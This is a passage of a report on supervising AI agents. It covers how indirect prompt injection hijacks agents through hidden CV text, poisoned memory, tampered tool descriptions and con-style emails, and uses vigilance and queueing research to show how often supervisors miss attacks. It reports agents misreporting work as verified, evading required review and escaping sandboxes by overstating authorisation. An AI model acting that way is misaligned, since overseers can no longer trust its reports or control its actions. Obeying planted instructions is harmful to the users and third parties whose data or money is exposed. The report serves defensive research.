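# Training people to detect manipulated AI agents, and supervising agents that act faster than people can check

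## How an agent is hijacked and what its supervisor can see

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps by using tools such as email, a web browser or a command line. Companies now run agents that write code, answer customers, query databases and book services. The employee who sets the task usually supervises the agent and is responsible for the result. Depending on the product, the supervisor approves the agent's actions, watches them or checks the work at the end. The employer counts on the supervisor to notice if an attacker has manipulated the agent, or if the agent is about to do harm on its own. Whether supervisors can do that, and whether training helps, depends first on how a manipulation works and how much of it appears on the supervisor's screen.

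### The loop and the hidden note

An agent runs in a loop. The model makes a plan, calls a tool, reads the result, adds it to its memory and plans again until the task is complete. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) divides the memory into the text currently in the model's input and a longer-lasting store that the agent can search.

A manager gives a recruiting agent a folder of CVs and a job description and asks for the best candidate. For each PDF, the agent's model calls a program to convert the file to text, then reads the text. After the last file, it writes a ranking with reasons. The manager typed one sentence, and most of what the model read came from people outside the company, any of whom may have written something meant for the agent.

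Li and colleagues built such a CV to test whether people notice a manipulated agent. An invisible layer in the PDF contains instructions that inflate the candidate's qualifications, crediting them with a superior educational background, and target a phrase from the job description, "extensive experience in mathematics". A manager who opens the file sees an ordinary CV, but the model receives both layers as plain text and ranks the candidate first.

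An indirect prompt injection is a set of instructions hidden in material an agent reads, such as a web page, an email or a file, which the agent then obeys. A hijacked agent is one that follows an attacker's instructions instead of, or as well as, its user's. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses nearly the same definition. It describes agent hijacking as the kind of indirect prompt injection in which an attacker plants malicious instructions in data that an agent may take in, and the agent then takes "unintended, harmful actions". CAISI treats hijacking as a new case of an old weakness in computer security, the failure to clearly separate trusted instructions from untrusted data.

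### Why data can act as an instruction

A language model receives the developer's rules, the manager's request, the text of the CV and its own earlier reasoning as one stream of text. Developers tag each part with a role, such as "user" or "tool", to show where it came from. They train the model to use text tagged "tool" as information and never to obey instructions in it.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether the tags determine how several models internally classify text. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different tags and trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity, so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tags. They then ran the classifiers on a conversation that included some of a model's own reasoning. With correct tags, the reasoning passages scored 85% on the measure for "own reasoning".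 They scored 85% again when the researchers relabelled the whole conversation as the user's, which showed that the score depended on the wording. The same kind of measure also predicted hijackings. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the role confusion was weakest to 70% where it was strongest.

So a note in a CV can hijack an agent by sounding like the manager, without breaking into anything. Ye and colleagues think current defences work mainly because models have memorised familiar attacks, which would leave them open to unfamiliar ones. It is hard to know whether this still holds for the newest models. Their hijacking rates have fallen a long way, but that could be because they now really tell roles apart or only because they have memorised more attacks.

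Planted text has also become more natural. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real attacks now resemble social engineering, in which a con artist tells a plausible story, more than blunt commands to ignore earlier instructions. One example in the paper, reported by outside researchers in 2025, is an email about restructuring materials from last Thursday's meeting. The writer lists a few chores, asserts that the recipient's assistant tool has full authorisation to fetch employee profiles, and asks it to submit an employee's name and address to a "compliance validation system". The attack worked half the time in testing. A supervisor who read the whole email could well mistake it for routine office work.

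On the open web, attackers more often hide their instructions from human readers. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports that searches by Google and the security firm Forcepoint found instructions in single-pixel or nearly transparent text, page metadata and code comments. Some were pranks, but one gave complete instructions for a PayPal transaction, aimed at any agent with payment access. Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, though Google measured a 32% rise in malicious instructions between November 2025 and February 2026.

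### Reading, memory and tools

The CV manipulates the agent through what it reads. Help Net Security's *Enterprises are racing to secure agentic AI deployments* (2026) describes a real case of this, in which an agent read hidden instructions in an issue (a kind of public bug report) planted on the code-hosting site GitHub and sent out data from private repositories. Few agents are safe from this by design. Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026) covers an independent review of 100 agents, 98% of which combined access to private data, exposure to outside content and the ability to act on the outside world.

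An attacker can also tamper with the reference material an agent stores. Li and colleagues put a forged developer guide into a coding agent's reference store. When a user asked how to add a software package, the agent retrieved the guide and recommended a malicious package with a deceptively familiar name. In recruiting, an attacker could similarly plant a forged hiring guideline. A manager who inspected every CV would find nothing wrong, in this round of hiring or the next, because the manipulation would be in the agent's store and not in the CVs.

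Tools are open to the same trick, because a model learns what a tool does from a written description, and the description is more text in the stream. In another of Li and colleagues' set-ups, the description of a ride-booking tool included an instruction to add $10 to a competitor's fare. The agent did the sum and presented a tidy, well-reasoned comparison with a false price in it. Such descriptions are already in circulation. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports on the security firm Ox Security, which examined some 542,000 open-source software components between July and October 2026. Among the suspicious servers that connect models to outside tools, 22% involved injected prompts or poisoned tools. (That is a share of the servers Ox had already flagged, so it gives no idea how common they are overall.)

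A tool can also be malicious itself. One fake package posed as an email connector and secretly copied outgoing messages to an attacker. In such a case, the model doesn't have to follow any bad instruction, and the agent's record of its own steps would show nothing wrong.

### Hijacked, mistaken or overeager

A model can rank the wrong candidate first without any attacker, since it may misread a date or give too much weight to polished prose. Agents also overstep on their own. iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use* cites examples that Anthropic published about its Claude Mythos 5 model. The model reported work as "verified end-to-end" without running it, and it tried to rewrite its code changes under the human operator's name, which would have bypassed a required second review.

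Later versions do this less. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports results from more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to confine the agent. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of them, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%. Most of the scenarios could only be solved by escaping, so neither figure shows how often this happens in ordinary work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the intermediate version, Mythos 5.1, is a better guide to that. Anthropic's internal monitoring caught the model working around safety checks or broken permission controls, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised, in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it covered. Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no aim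 of its own.

These cases look alike to the manager, who sees a ranking, a name at the top and a fluent paragraph of reasons. They differ in their cause, which is in text the manager has not read. Asking the agent may not help, because a hijacked model may invent plausible explanations for what it did, as Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) warn in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*. The difference matters because a manager can correct a mistake and move on, whereas a planted note will probably keep working on later runs until someone finds it.

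### What each form of supervision shows

Products offer supervisors some mix of five arrangements.

| Form of supervision | When the person looks | What the person sees | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step approval: the agent asks permission before each single action | Before every action | The next action, such as a file to open or an email to send | The text that prompted the action, and where the sequence is heading |
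| Plan approval: a person approves the agent's intended course once | Before the agent starts | The intended steps | Everything the agent reads afterwards, including planted instructions |
| Live watching | During the run | Actions as they happen, sometimes with the model's reasoning | Most of the text inside the files and pages the agent opens |
| Stopping | During the run, once something looks wrong | Only what the person was already watching | Harm from actions the agent has already finished |
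| Review afterwards | After the run | The final answer, and a log for anyone who opens it | Whatever the answer omits and whatever the agent has deleted |

Step approval does little for the manager in the recruiting example. The agent would request permission to open one CV, open the next and save the ranking, which is exactly what the manager asked it to do. The hijacking happens between two of those steps, when the agent makes a judgement that doesn't require approval.

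Step approval is more useful when the attack requires a conspicuous act. Li and colleagues also built a mail agent that received an attacker's email telling it to collect personal information from other messages, send it back in a reply, and then delete both the request and the reply. With step approval, the supervisor would be asked to approve sending personal details to a stranger and could refuse. OpenAI has put a narrower version into ChatGPT. When an automatic check detects that the assistant is about to pass information from a conversation to a third party, the system either blocks the transfer or shows the user the information and asks for confirmation. The recruiting attack would not trigger this check, because it sends no data out.

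Plan approval comes too early to catch the hijack. The manager agrees to "read the CVs, compare them with the job description, rank them" before the agent has opened the file containing the note, and the hijacked agent then follows the approved plan exactly. Plan approval can help with an overeager agent whose plan already contains a step that nobody wanted.

A supervisor can stop a hijacked agent only if something visible happens while there is still time to act. In the review of 100 agents, 38% completed irreversible actions before any monitoring could plausibly respond. Another 37% kept good logs but had weak defences against the harm, so the logs were useful mainly for working out afterwards what had gone wrong.

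Those logs are the supervisor's best source of evidence, but Dziemian and colleagues note that users tend to see only the agent's final response, and that the full record is too long and complex to inspect in practice. In one of their scenarios, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A planted message makes the assistant mark a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, and the user sees nothing odd in the result. The recruiting agent's log, if it keeps everything the tools returned, would contain the hidden note word for word. Finding the note would be more work than reading the CVs themselves, because the manager would have to read the extracted text of every CV in the folder.

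### Why it is unlike spotting a phishing email

Most large employers already train staff to spot phishing, fraudulent messages that trick people into clicking a link or giving up a password. Hijacked agents present a different situation, as Li and colleagues explain. An employee's job is to inspect a phishing email, which arrives uninvited from a stranger, whereas a manager chose the agent, gave it the task and expects good work back. The user's question therefore changes, as they put it, from "Is this safe?" to "Is this done?"

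The deception also takes two stages. The attacker fools the agent, and the agent then delivers the result in its usual voice. An odd sender address, a strange link or a sudden deadline can give away a phishing email. Here the agent read the suspicious message, and the manager sees only the ranking of candidates, which has none of these signs. It comes from the right system, in the expected format, and answers the question the manager asked.

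Some habits for detecting phishing should carry over, mainly checking a claim against a second source. A manager who opens the winning CV and looks for the superior education and the mathematics will not find them. But the manager used the agent to avoid reading CVs, and a manager who reads every candidate's CV hardly needs the agent.

### How often attacks succeed

Researchers measure hijacking by deliberately attacking agents. CAISI used AgentDojo, a test framework from ETH Zurich with simulated office, travel, messaging and banking environments. Each scenario pairs a legitimate task from the user with a malicious one planted in the data, and the agent counts as hijacked if it completes the malicious one. CAISI tested a model from October 2024, so the figures are out of date, but two lessons still apply. First, an attack written for a particular model can work far better than existing attacks.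 The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, while the strongest new one, which a team wrote for the model being tested, succeeded 81% of the time. Second, repeated attempts make an attack more likely to succeed. On a set of five malicious tasks, average success rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25.

The broadest measurement from 2026 comes from a competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Every model was hijacked at least once, as CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* points out, and more capable models were not reliably more resistant. In most scenarios an attack counted only if the agent's final answer also gave no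 sign of it, so a user reading the answer would miss most of these hijackings.

The percentages may not reflect how often real attacks succeed. Participants could see the whole preceding conversation and knew which action they had to trigger, advantages that a real attacker seldom has. But the attempts also include every clumsy first try, and a better attacker succeeds more often. OpenAI reports that its automated attacker, GPT-Red, found a working attack in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for people.

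Newer models resist hijacking better, some of them much better. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results from July in which attackers hijacked Claude Opus 5 in 0.2% of cases on a single attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts. Within 15 attempts, they hijacked Meta's Muse Spark, the most resistant model from any other developer, in 16.5% of cases and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 20.0%.

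Whether an attack succeeds can depend as much on the setting and safeguards as on the model. In Anthropic's tests of browser agents, 8.0% of attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 alone and 1.4% succeeded when it had improved safeguards. VentureBeat reports that no attacks succeeded against its successor, Opus 4.6, in a restricted coding environment. When Opus 4.6 operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, attackers succeeded at least once in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

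These rates are all per attack or per series of attacks. How often attackers take over a working agent also depends on how often anyone tries, and most CVs contain no hidden note. Dziemian and colleagues still consider even the low rates a meaningful risk, because a company's agents may take in thousands of outside documents a day.

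## What theory says about watching for rare failures

Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions in a week, and an attacker has hijacked one of those actions. This rate is invented but plausible, since Anthropic's monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety checks even less often. A skilled supervisor reviews every action. She raises the alarm on 90% of hijacked actions (her hit rate) and 5% of harmless ones (her false-alarm rate).

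Five per cent of 9,999 harmless actions is about 500 false alarms. There is at most one true alarm, and 0.9 on average. Fewer than 1 alarm in 500 is therefore real, even though the supervisor judges 95% of harmless actions correctly. The cause is the low base rate, which is the share of reviewed actions that are hijacked. The 90% detection rate is a placeholder until the experiments on agent supervisors supply measured rates.

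### Suspicion and skill

Psychologists have applied signal detection theory to watching for rare failures since the early 1960s. The theory assumes that every action gives the supervisor an impression, weak or strong, that something is wrong. The strength of these impressions follows one bell curve for harmless actions and another, higher on average, for hijacked actions, and the two curves overlap. The supervisor picks a threshold and raises the alarm when an impression is stronger than that.

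The distance between the peaks of the two curves, counted in standard deviations, is the supervisor's sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime":

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve. It gives 0 for 50%, 1.28 for 90% and −1.64 for 5%, so the supervisor's d′ is 1.28 + 1.64, or about 2.9.

Telling her to be more suspicious lowers her threshold but doesn't move the curves, so she catches more hijacked actions but also stops more harmless ones. Teaching her to tell hijacked actions from harmless ones moves the curves apart, which raises d′. The formula gives the results of each change for the same 10,000 actions.

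| Supervisor | d′ | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 2.9 | 90% | 5% | 500 | 1 in 560 |
| More suspicious | 2.9 | 99% | 27% | 2,740 | 1 in 2,800 |
| More relaxed | 2.9 | 43% | 0.1% | 10 | 1 in 24 |
| More skilled | 4.0 | 90% | 0.3% | 33 | 1 in 37 |
| Far more skilled | 5.0 | 90% | 0.01% | 1 | 1 in 2 |

A d′ of 5 is a lot to ask. In one early set of watchkeeping experiments, it ranged from 1 to 3.

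The distinction also affects how to judge a training course. A course that only teaches people to distrust agents will lower their threshold for raising an alarm, so they will catch more of the hijacked test cases without getting better at telling hijacked agents from normal ones. Evaluators therefore have to count false alarms too. *Beyond detection rate* makes the same criticism of research on sustained attention, which relies heavily on detection rates alone.

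*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who must detect inaccurate or unfair outputs. For agents, the theory implies that d′ depends as much on what the screen shows as on the person. The two curves coincide for the recruiting agent's request to save its ranking, so d′ is zero and neither suspicion nor skill will help until the manager looks at something else. The curves are much further apart for the mail agent's request to send personal details to a stranger.

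### Attention over a long watch

The calculation assumes that the supervisor is as alert at action 9,000 as at action 10. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth tested a similar assumption for the Royal Air Force, using a simulated radar display called the Clock Test. A pointer moved round in regular steps, and people had to report when it occasionally made a double step. Their detections fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session.

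Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, review the 75 years of research that followed Mackworth's work. They report that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline he had found. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. In a later experiment, 30-second interruptions every five minutes also helped markedly.

Researchers still disagree about what declines. In 1963 Broadbent and Gregory concluded that watchers keep their sensitivity but set a stricter threshold as time passes. In the same year Mackworth and Taylor found that sensitivity itself (d′) fell. Parasuraman later argued that sensitivity drops only when events come quickly and the watcher has to compare each one with a standard held in memory. See and colleagues then pooled 138 experimental conditions and found that sensitivity fell in the vast majority,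 across many kinds of task. Klein and Feltmate note that others have since challenged that result, partly because many of these studies recorded so few false alarms. Watchers may also daydream or look away for a while. Hits and false alarms then fall together, and the data look like a mixture of a stricter threshold and lower sensitivity.

Supervising an agent resembles the combination that Parasuraman found bad for sustained attention, because requests can arrive every few seconds and the supervisor has to compare each one with a remembered idea of the task. Most of the evidence comes from people watching for flashes, tones and digits, though, and a request to run a command might hold attention better because it has more meaning than a flash. On the other hand, watchers in some classic studies saw about 30 targets an hour, while a supervisor could go for days without seeing a hijacked action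 if only one action in 10,000 were hijacked.

### Why people miss rare things

People miss rare targets even when they haven't been watching for long. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) gave volunteers an artificial baggage-screening task. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in 50% of images, and 30% when they appeared in 1%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this increase in misses the low-prevalence effect.

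The volunteers were giving up early. At 1% prevalence, they took less time to decide correctly that an image was empty than to find a target, which is very unusual in search experiments. Some misses may also have happened because people were used to pressing the "nothing there" key and pressed it by mistake. That explanation works better for easy searches than for realistic X-ray images, where the effect has been harder to eliminate. In the X-ray version, false alarms fell as misses rose, while d′ barely changed, so rarity had raised the threshold for reporting a target. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, describe this as the consistent finding across the field. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute more of the misses to inattention, after tracking how often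 60 people's minds wandered as they searched for common or rare targets.

Expertise doesn't reliably protect against missing rare targets. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a single session, where half had cancer. The hospital's experts missed a much higher percentage of the cancers during normal screening than the six radiologists did in that session.

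Mitroff and Biggs, in *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, analysed millions of searches from the smartphone game Airport Scanner. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A rate of 0.15% is still fifteen times the rate in the example, where one action in 10,000 is hijacked. If the supervisor's hit rate were 27% instead of 90%, she would probably miss the hijacked action. The exact figure may not apply to her, because people playing a phone game have less reason to concentrate than someone with a company's bank account at stake.

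Caruso and colleagues describe several experiments, including one on spotting road hazards, in which people became reluctant to report rare targets only if they learned after each trial whether they had been right. An agent's supervisor gets distorted feedback. She approves a request, sees nothing bad happen, and concludes that the request was harmless. If the agent was hijacked and concealed it, she draws the same conclusion even though she missed the attack. No experiment described here tests that situation, but it looks closer to the condition with feedback.

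Most remedies for the effect have failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven that Wolfe's group tried, including working in pairs and forced slower answers. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, and they also raised false alarms. *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy* reports a more hopeful result from three experiments with about 40 adults each. People picked out the item most similar to a target every time, instead of judging whether a target was present, and this greatly reduced the effect without any training. A supervisor could try something similar by asking which of an agent's last 50 actions looks most like the work of a hijacker.

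### The ironies of automation

In these experiments, people only have to search. A supervisor also has to understand the work well enough to recognise a fault and take over. Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automation makes both harder. She observed that in industrial plants, designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to watch the automatic system and step in when it fails.

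An operator who only watches loses skill through lack of practice, and then has to take over when something is already wrong and the job demands more skill than usual. He also lacks a feel for what the plant is doing. Operators who ran a process by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to develop that feel. An employee who gets a permission request from an agent in the middle of a meeting has had no time to do the same.

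Bainbridge also worried that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of people who had once run them by hand, skills that later generations could not be expected to have. The manager in the recruiting example may have read CVs for ten years before handing the task to an agent, but her successor may start without that experience.

Bainbridge thought that people could not watch steadily for unlikely faults for more than about half an hour, and that automatic alarms should do it instead. That left the question of who would notice a broken alarm. Making operators keep a log would not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge called monitoring a computer that decides faster than a person, and on more information, "an impossible task". The operator cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules, and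 can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. If the company brought in the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear why the operator's view should prevail.

That is a little too strong for agents, since a manager can check the winning CV without retracing how the agent compared 200 candidates. But an attacker may be trying to hide the fault, which Bainbridge's operators did not face. Her last irony is that the most reliable systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the most spending on training, and this applies directly to agents.

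*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed studies of two related ways people trust automation too much. Complacency is checking an automated system too little. Automation bias is the tendency to accept what the system says or does without enough checking, either by acting on bad advice or by overlooking a problem the system didn't flag. Complacency appeared when people had several tasks at once and the manual tasks competed with the automated one for their attention. It affected both experts and novices, and simple practice did not overcome it.

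Companies deploy agents under almost exactly those conditions, because whatever the manager does with the time she saves competes with watching the agent.

### Does supervising wear down the supervisor?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) combine these ideas in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper about agents. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that using an agent wears away the abilities needed to supervise it.

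The argument is roughly that an agent's user has to pursue her own goal while also approving actions, checking results and foreseeing side effects, with far more on the screen than she can read. She gets tired and approves on quick impressions. Because the agent does the work, she also gets less practice at the reasoning she needs to judge it, so her skill and grasp of the situation decline. Developers may then treat her approvals as evidence of success and train agents on them. The agents would learn to produce confident summaries and simplified plans that a tired person will approve, which would make the next round of supervision worse.

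Some of these steps have evidence from agents behind them. For others, Mitchell and colleagues rely on different technology.

| Step in the argument | Evidence they cite from agents | Evidence they cite from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated approvals dull attention | Accounts from developers and vendors | Boredom among people supervising several drones |
| Supervisors use shortcuts | Developers who took an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do, and passing tests as proof of correct code | People who took fluent chatbot answers as accurate |
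| Supervisors lose track of the work | Developers who felt distant from code they had to review | Experiments on automation from the 1990s |
| Skills fade | None | Doctors performing colonoscopies after exposure to AI; brain recordings of people writing essays with a chatbot |
| Approvals from tired people make agents harder to supervise | None; they call the loop "potential" | Users' preference for chatbots that flatter them |

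The agent evidence is mostly about how supervisors behave now, and most of it concerns software developers. It shows shortcuts and weak engagement, but not that the same people supervised better before they had agents, which is what "degrades" implies. To establish a decline, researchers would have to plant faults in agents' work and track the same supervisors' hit rates and false-alarm rates over months.

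The slogan also conflates doing work with checking it. The colonoscopy study concerns doctors who had worked with AI assistance, and Bainbridge's operators lost skill because they had stopped running the plant themselves. In both cases the likely cause is doing less of the work, and careful checking might even help preserve a skill. If doing less is the cause, occasional work without the agent should help. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this, and Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift. This decline can only affect skills that people already have. A recruiter may get worse at spotting a padded CV, but she probably never knew what a prompt injection looks like because nobody has taught her.

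Mitchell and colleagues answer several objections, including the claim that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that a person must authorise while a plan is already running. This is a good reason to think that supervising agents is harder, but it doesn't show that people won't improve at it. They also cite the brain recordings, which provide little evidence about whether anyone would catch a hijacked agent. Their case is stronger against the view that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, because users seldom read explanations closely, explanations can be wrong, and no interface by itself removes the fatigue of a long session.

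### When not looking is sensible

A supervisor who stops reading most requests may have correctly judged that they aren't worth reading. If agents take 10,000 actions a week, reviewing each for a minute takes 167 hours, or about four people's full-time work. If a minute of staff time costs $1, the company spends $10,000 to catch an average of 0.9 hijacked actions, which is worthwhile only if a hijacking would cost more than about $11,000. If 200 of the actions send money or data out of the company, and any serious attack has to go through one of them, reviewing only those costs $200 and is worthwhile if a hijacking would cost more than about $220.

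Signal detection theory leads to the same place. The best threshold depends on the base rate p and on the costs of the two kinds of error. A supervisor who wants to minimise the expected cost should raise the alarm only when what she sees is at least β times as likely to come from a hijacked action as from a harmless one, where

β = ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

If p is 1 in 10,000 and a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, β is about 100, so she should let mildly odd requests through, though an observer might call that complacent. Mitroff describes similar behaviour in the Airport Scanner players, who seemed highly sensitive to how often each item appeared and gave the rarest ones low priority. Even Mitchell and colleagues call shortcuts practical, and they want companies to save people's attention for decisions that need human judgement.

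The calculation assumes that the supervisor knows p and bears any loss herself. She seldom learns about the hijackings she missed, so her estimate of p is likely to be too low. She also saves a minute by skipping a check, while her employer or a customer may bear the resulting loss.

Unlike a tumour on a scan, an attacker can also adapt to what the supervisor ignores. An attacker who learns that a company's staff check payments and skip file edits will put the attack in a file edit. The supervisor could also read a random sample of the actions she would otherwise skip. If she reads 100 of the remaining 9,800 actions, the chance that the hijacked one is among them is about 1%.

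## How an agent's speed limits human review

A supervisor who finds the hijacked action on Friday may still be too late, because the agent sent the money on Tuesday. To prevent the harm, she has to meet a condition about time:

time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time until the harm is irreversible

A reviewer's time to intervene starts running when the first sign of trouble appears on her screen. If the agent has to wait for her permission, that time stops running while it waits, and the limit becomes how many requests she can answer properly in a day.

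### A deletion, a payment and a slow leak

*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) recorded how 43 developers used two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, between September 2025 and June 2026. The model typically took about five seconds to write its next step, and the tool it called typically finished in 0.3 seconds. A review of reading studies cited in *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found that adults read about 238 words a minute, which is about 20 words in five seconds. If an agent is about to delete a folder of customer files and doesn't ask first, the supervisor has roughly five seconds to read the command, realise that the folder matters and reach the stop button. Training won't make anyone fast enough to do that reliably. A backup would help more, because it would make the deletion reversible.

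The payment system determines how long she has to check a payment. If the agent schedules a transfer at 2 p.m. and the company releases transfers at 5 p.m., she has three hours, which is enough for a slow, careful check. If the bank sends the transfer instantly, she has no more time than she had for the deletion.

A slow leak causes harm gradually. Suppose a hijacked agent copies 50 customer records an hour out of a database of 10,000. The first record leaves within seconds and the last after more than eight days. The number of records lost is the rate of the leak multiplied by the time the supervisor takes to notice, decide and act. If she notices after 48 hours and stops the agent at once, the company loses 2,400 records. Deciding and acting take minutes, so the loss depends almost entirely on how soon she notices. But a leak this slow is hard to notice, because each outgoing report looks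 like the one before.

### How fast agents and people work

| | Agent | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Writes 34–47 tokens a second | Reads about 5 tokens a second |
| Code | Writes 140–200 lines a minute | Reads 20–40 lines a minute |
| Taking a turn | Typically finishes a request in 38 seconds | Typically sends the next message after 1.4 minutes |

A token is a fragment of text, about three-quarters of an English word. Zhu and colleagues measured the agents' writing speed and both figures for turns. The code figures are the least reliable in the table because Long and colleagues took them from a blog post. The agents' writing speed also includes reasoning that the supervisor may never see, so the gap for visible text is smaller than the one in the table.

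Planted instructions arrive in what the agent reads, and checking that takes longer than checking what it writes. In the recordings, a typical step added about 875 tokens of new text to the model's input, such as file contents and command output. A person needs almost three minutes to read that much. An average request took about nine steps, so reading all the new text would take about 24 minutes, while the agent finished in 4.3 minutes.

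An agent's speed is less alarming when measured in actions. An average request involved 10.8 tool calls over 4.3 minutes, or only 2.5 a minute, because agents spend much of their time waiting for slow tools such as test runs. When the tools respond quickly, an agent completes a step about every five seconds, or 12 a minute. Run length also varies widely, with half of the requests finishing within 38 seconds and 1 in 100 taking more than 44 minutes.

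*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in almost 18,000 sessions that open-source developers had agreed to share. Claude Code's typical turn lasted about 20 seconds, but 1 turn in 1,000 lasted 55 minutes or more. In 48% of the Claude Code sessions, the agent also started another agent, called a subagent, and gave it at least one task, so a developer who thinks she is watching one agent may be responsible for several.

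Agents that click and type on a screen, as a person would, are slower. Su, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, report an average of 6.5 seconds between looking at the screen and acting on OSWorld, a set of desktop test tasks, and 4 to 15 seconds on Android phones. A supervisor could follow most of those clicks, but if she had to approve each one, the screen could change while the agent waited. Su and colleagues note that a pop-up arriving between the look and the action can lower task success by 47%. An approval that took 20 seconds would lengthen the gap from 6.5 seconds to 26.5, and the button she approved may have moved by then.

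### Review as a queue

Suppose a dozen average agents take 30 actions a minute between them, and the supervisor needs 20 seconds to check each one. She clears 3 a minute, so the backlog grows by 27 a minute. After ten minutes she has 270 unchecked actions, which is an hour and a half of work. *AI Space Physics* (2026) expresses this as a rule for each period:

new backlog = old backlog + arrivals − reviews (and never less than zero)

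If actions arrive faster on average than the reviewer can clear them, the backlog grows and reviews come later and later. That delay counts as time to notice in the condition above.

If agents have to stop for approval before each action, no unchecked actions pile up, but the work takes longer. Holding 200 actions for 20 seconds each adds about 67 minutes. An agent working at the average 2.5 actions a minute would then need nearly two and a half hours for an 80-minute job. This estimate is for a supervisor who is ready to answer each request. If she took 1.4 minutes over each one, as the developers typically did before sending their next message, the delay would be 4 hours and 40 minutes.

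Trouble starts well before the supervisor reaches full capacity. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard result from queueing theory to people who review AI output:

average wait = u / (1 − u) × (1 + c²) / 2 × average checking time

Here u is the share of the reviewer's time that arriving work takes up, and c measures how much checking times vary (their standard deviation divided by their average). The formula assumes work arrives at random moments. The waits below are for a c of 1 and an average check of 20 seconds.

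| Actions arriving per minute | Share of her time | Average wait before she starts a check |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 50% | 20 seconds |
| 2.5 | 83% | 1 minute 40 seconds |
| 2.7 | 90% | 3 minutes |
| 2.97 | 99% | 33 minutes |
| 3 or more | 100% or more | Grows without limit |

A single average agent would take up 83% of the reviewer's working time. Agents work in bursts, which would make the waits for review even longer.

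A real supervisor would check faster to keep the queue from growing forever. Bartolucci and Vivo show mathematically that the rational response to having too much to review is to examine only the riskier outputs and spend less time even on those. There is some evidence that people behave this way. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours for each application when they are promoted. They then search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less likely to be valid.

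*Flow-by-Flow* states that the number of outputs multiplied by the time each one needs must not exceed the reviewer's available time. A lone supervisor who reviews 10,000 actions in a 40-hour week has about 14 seconds for each. An employer who looks only at the queue will see that she is keeping up, but not what has happened to the share of problems she catches.

### What a sample catches

If the supervisor can't check everything, she can check a random share of the actions. Call that share f, and her hit rate on the actions she checks h. She catches any one harmful action with probability f × h, because she has to pick it and then recognise it. She misses it with probability 1 − fh. If there are k harmful actions and the outcomes are independent, she misses all of them with probability (1 − fh)^k, so

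chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − fh)^k

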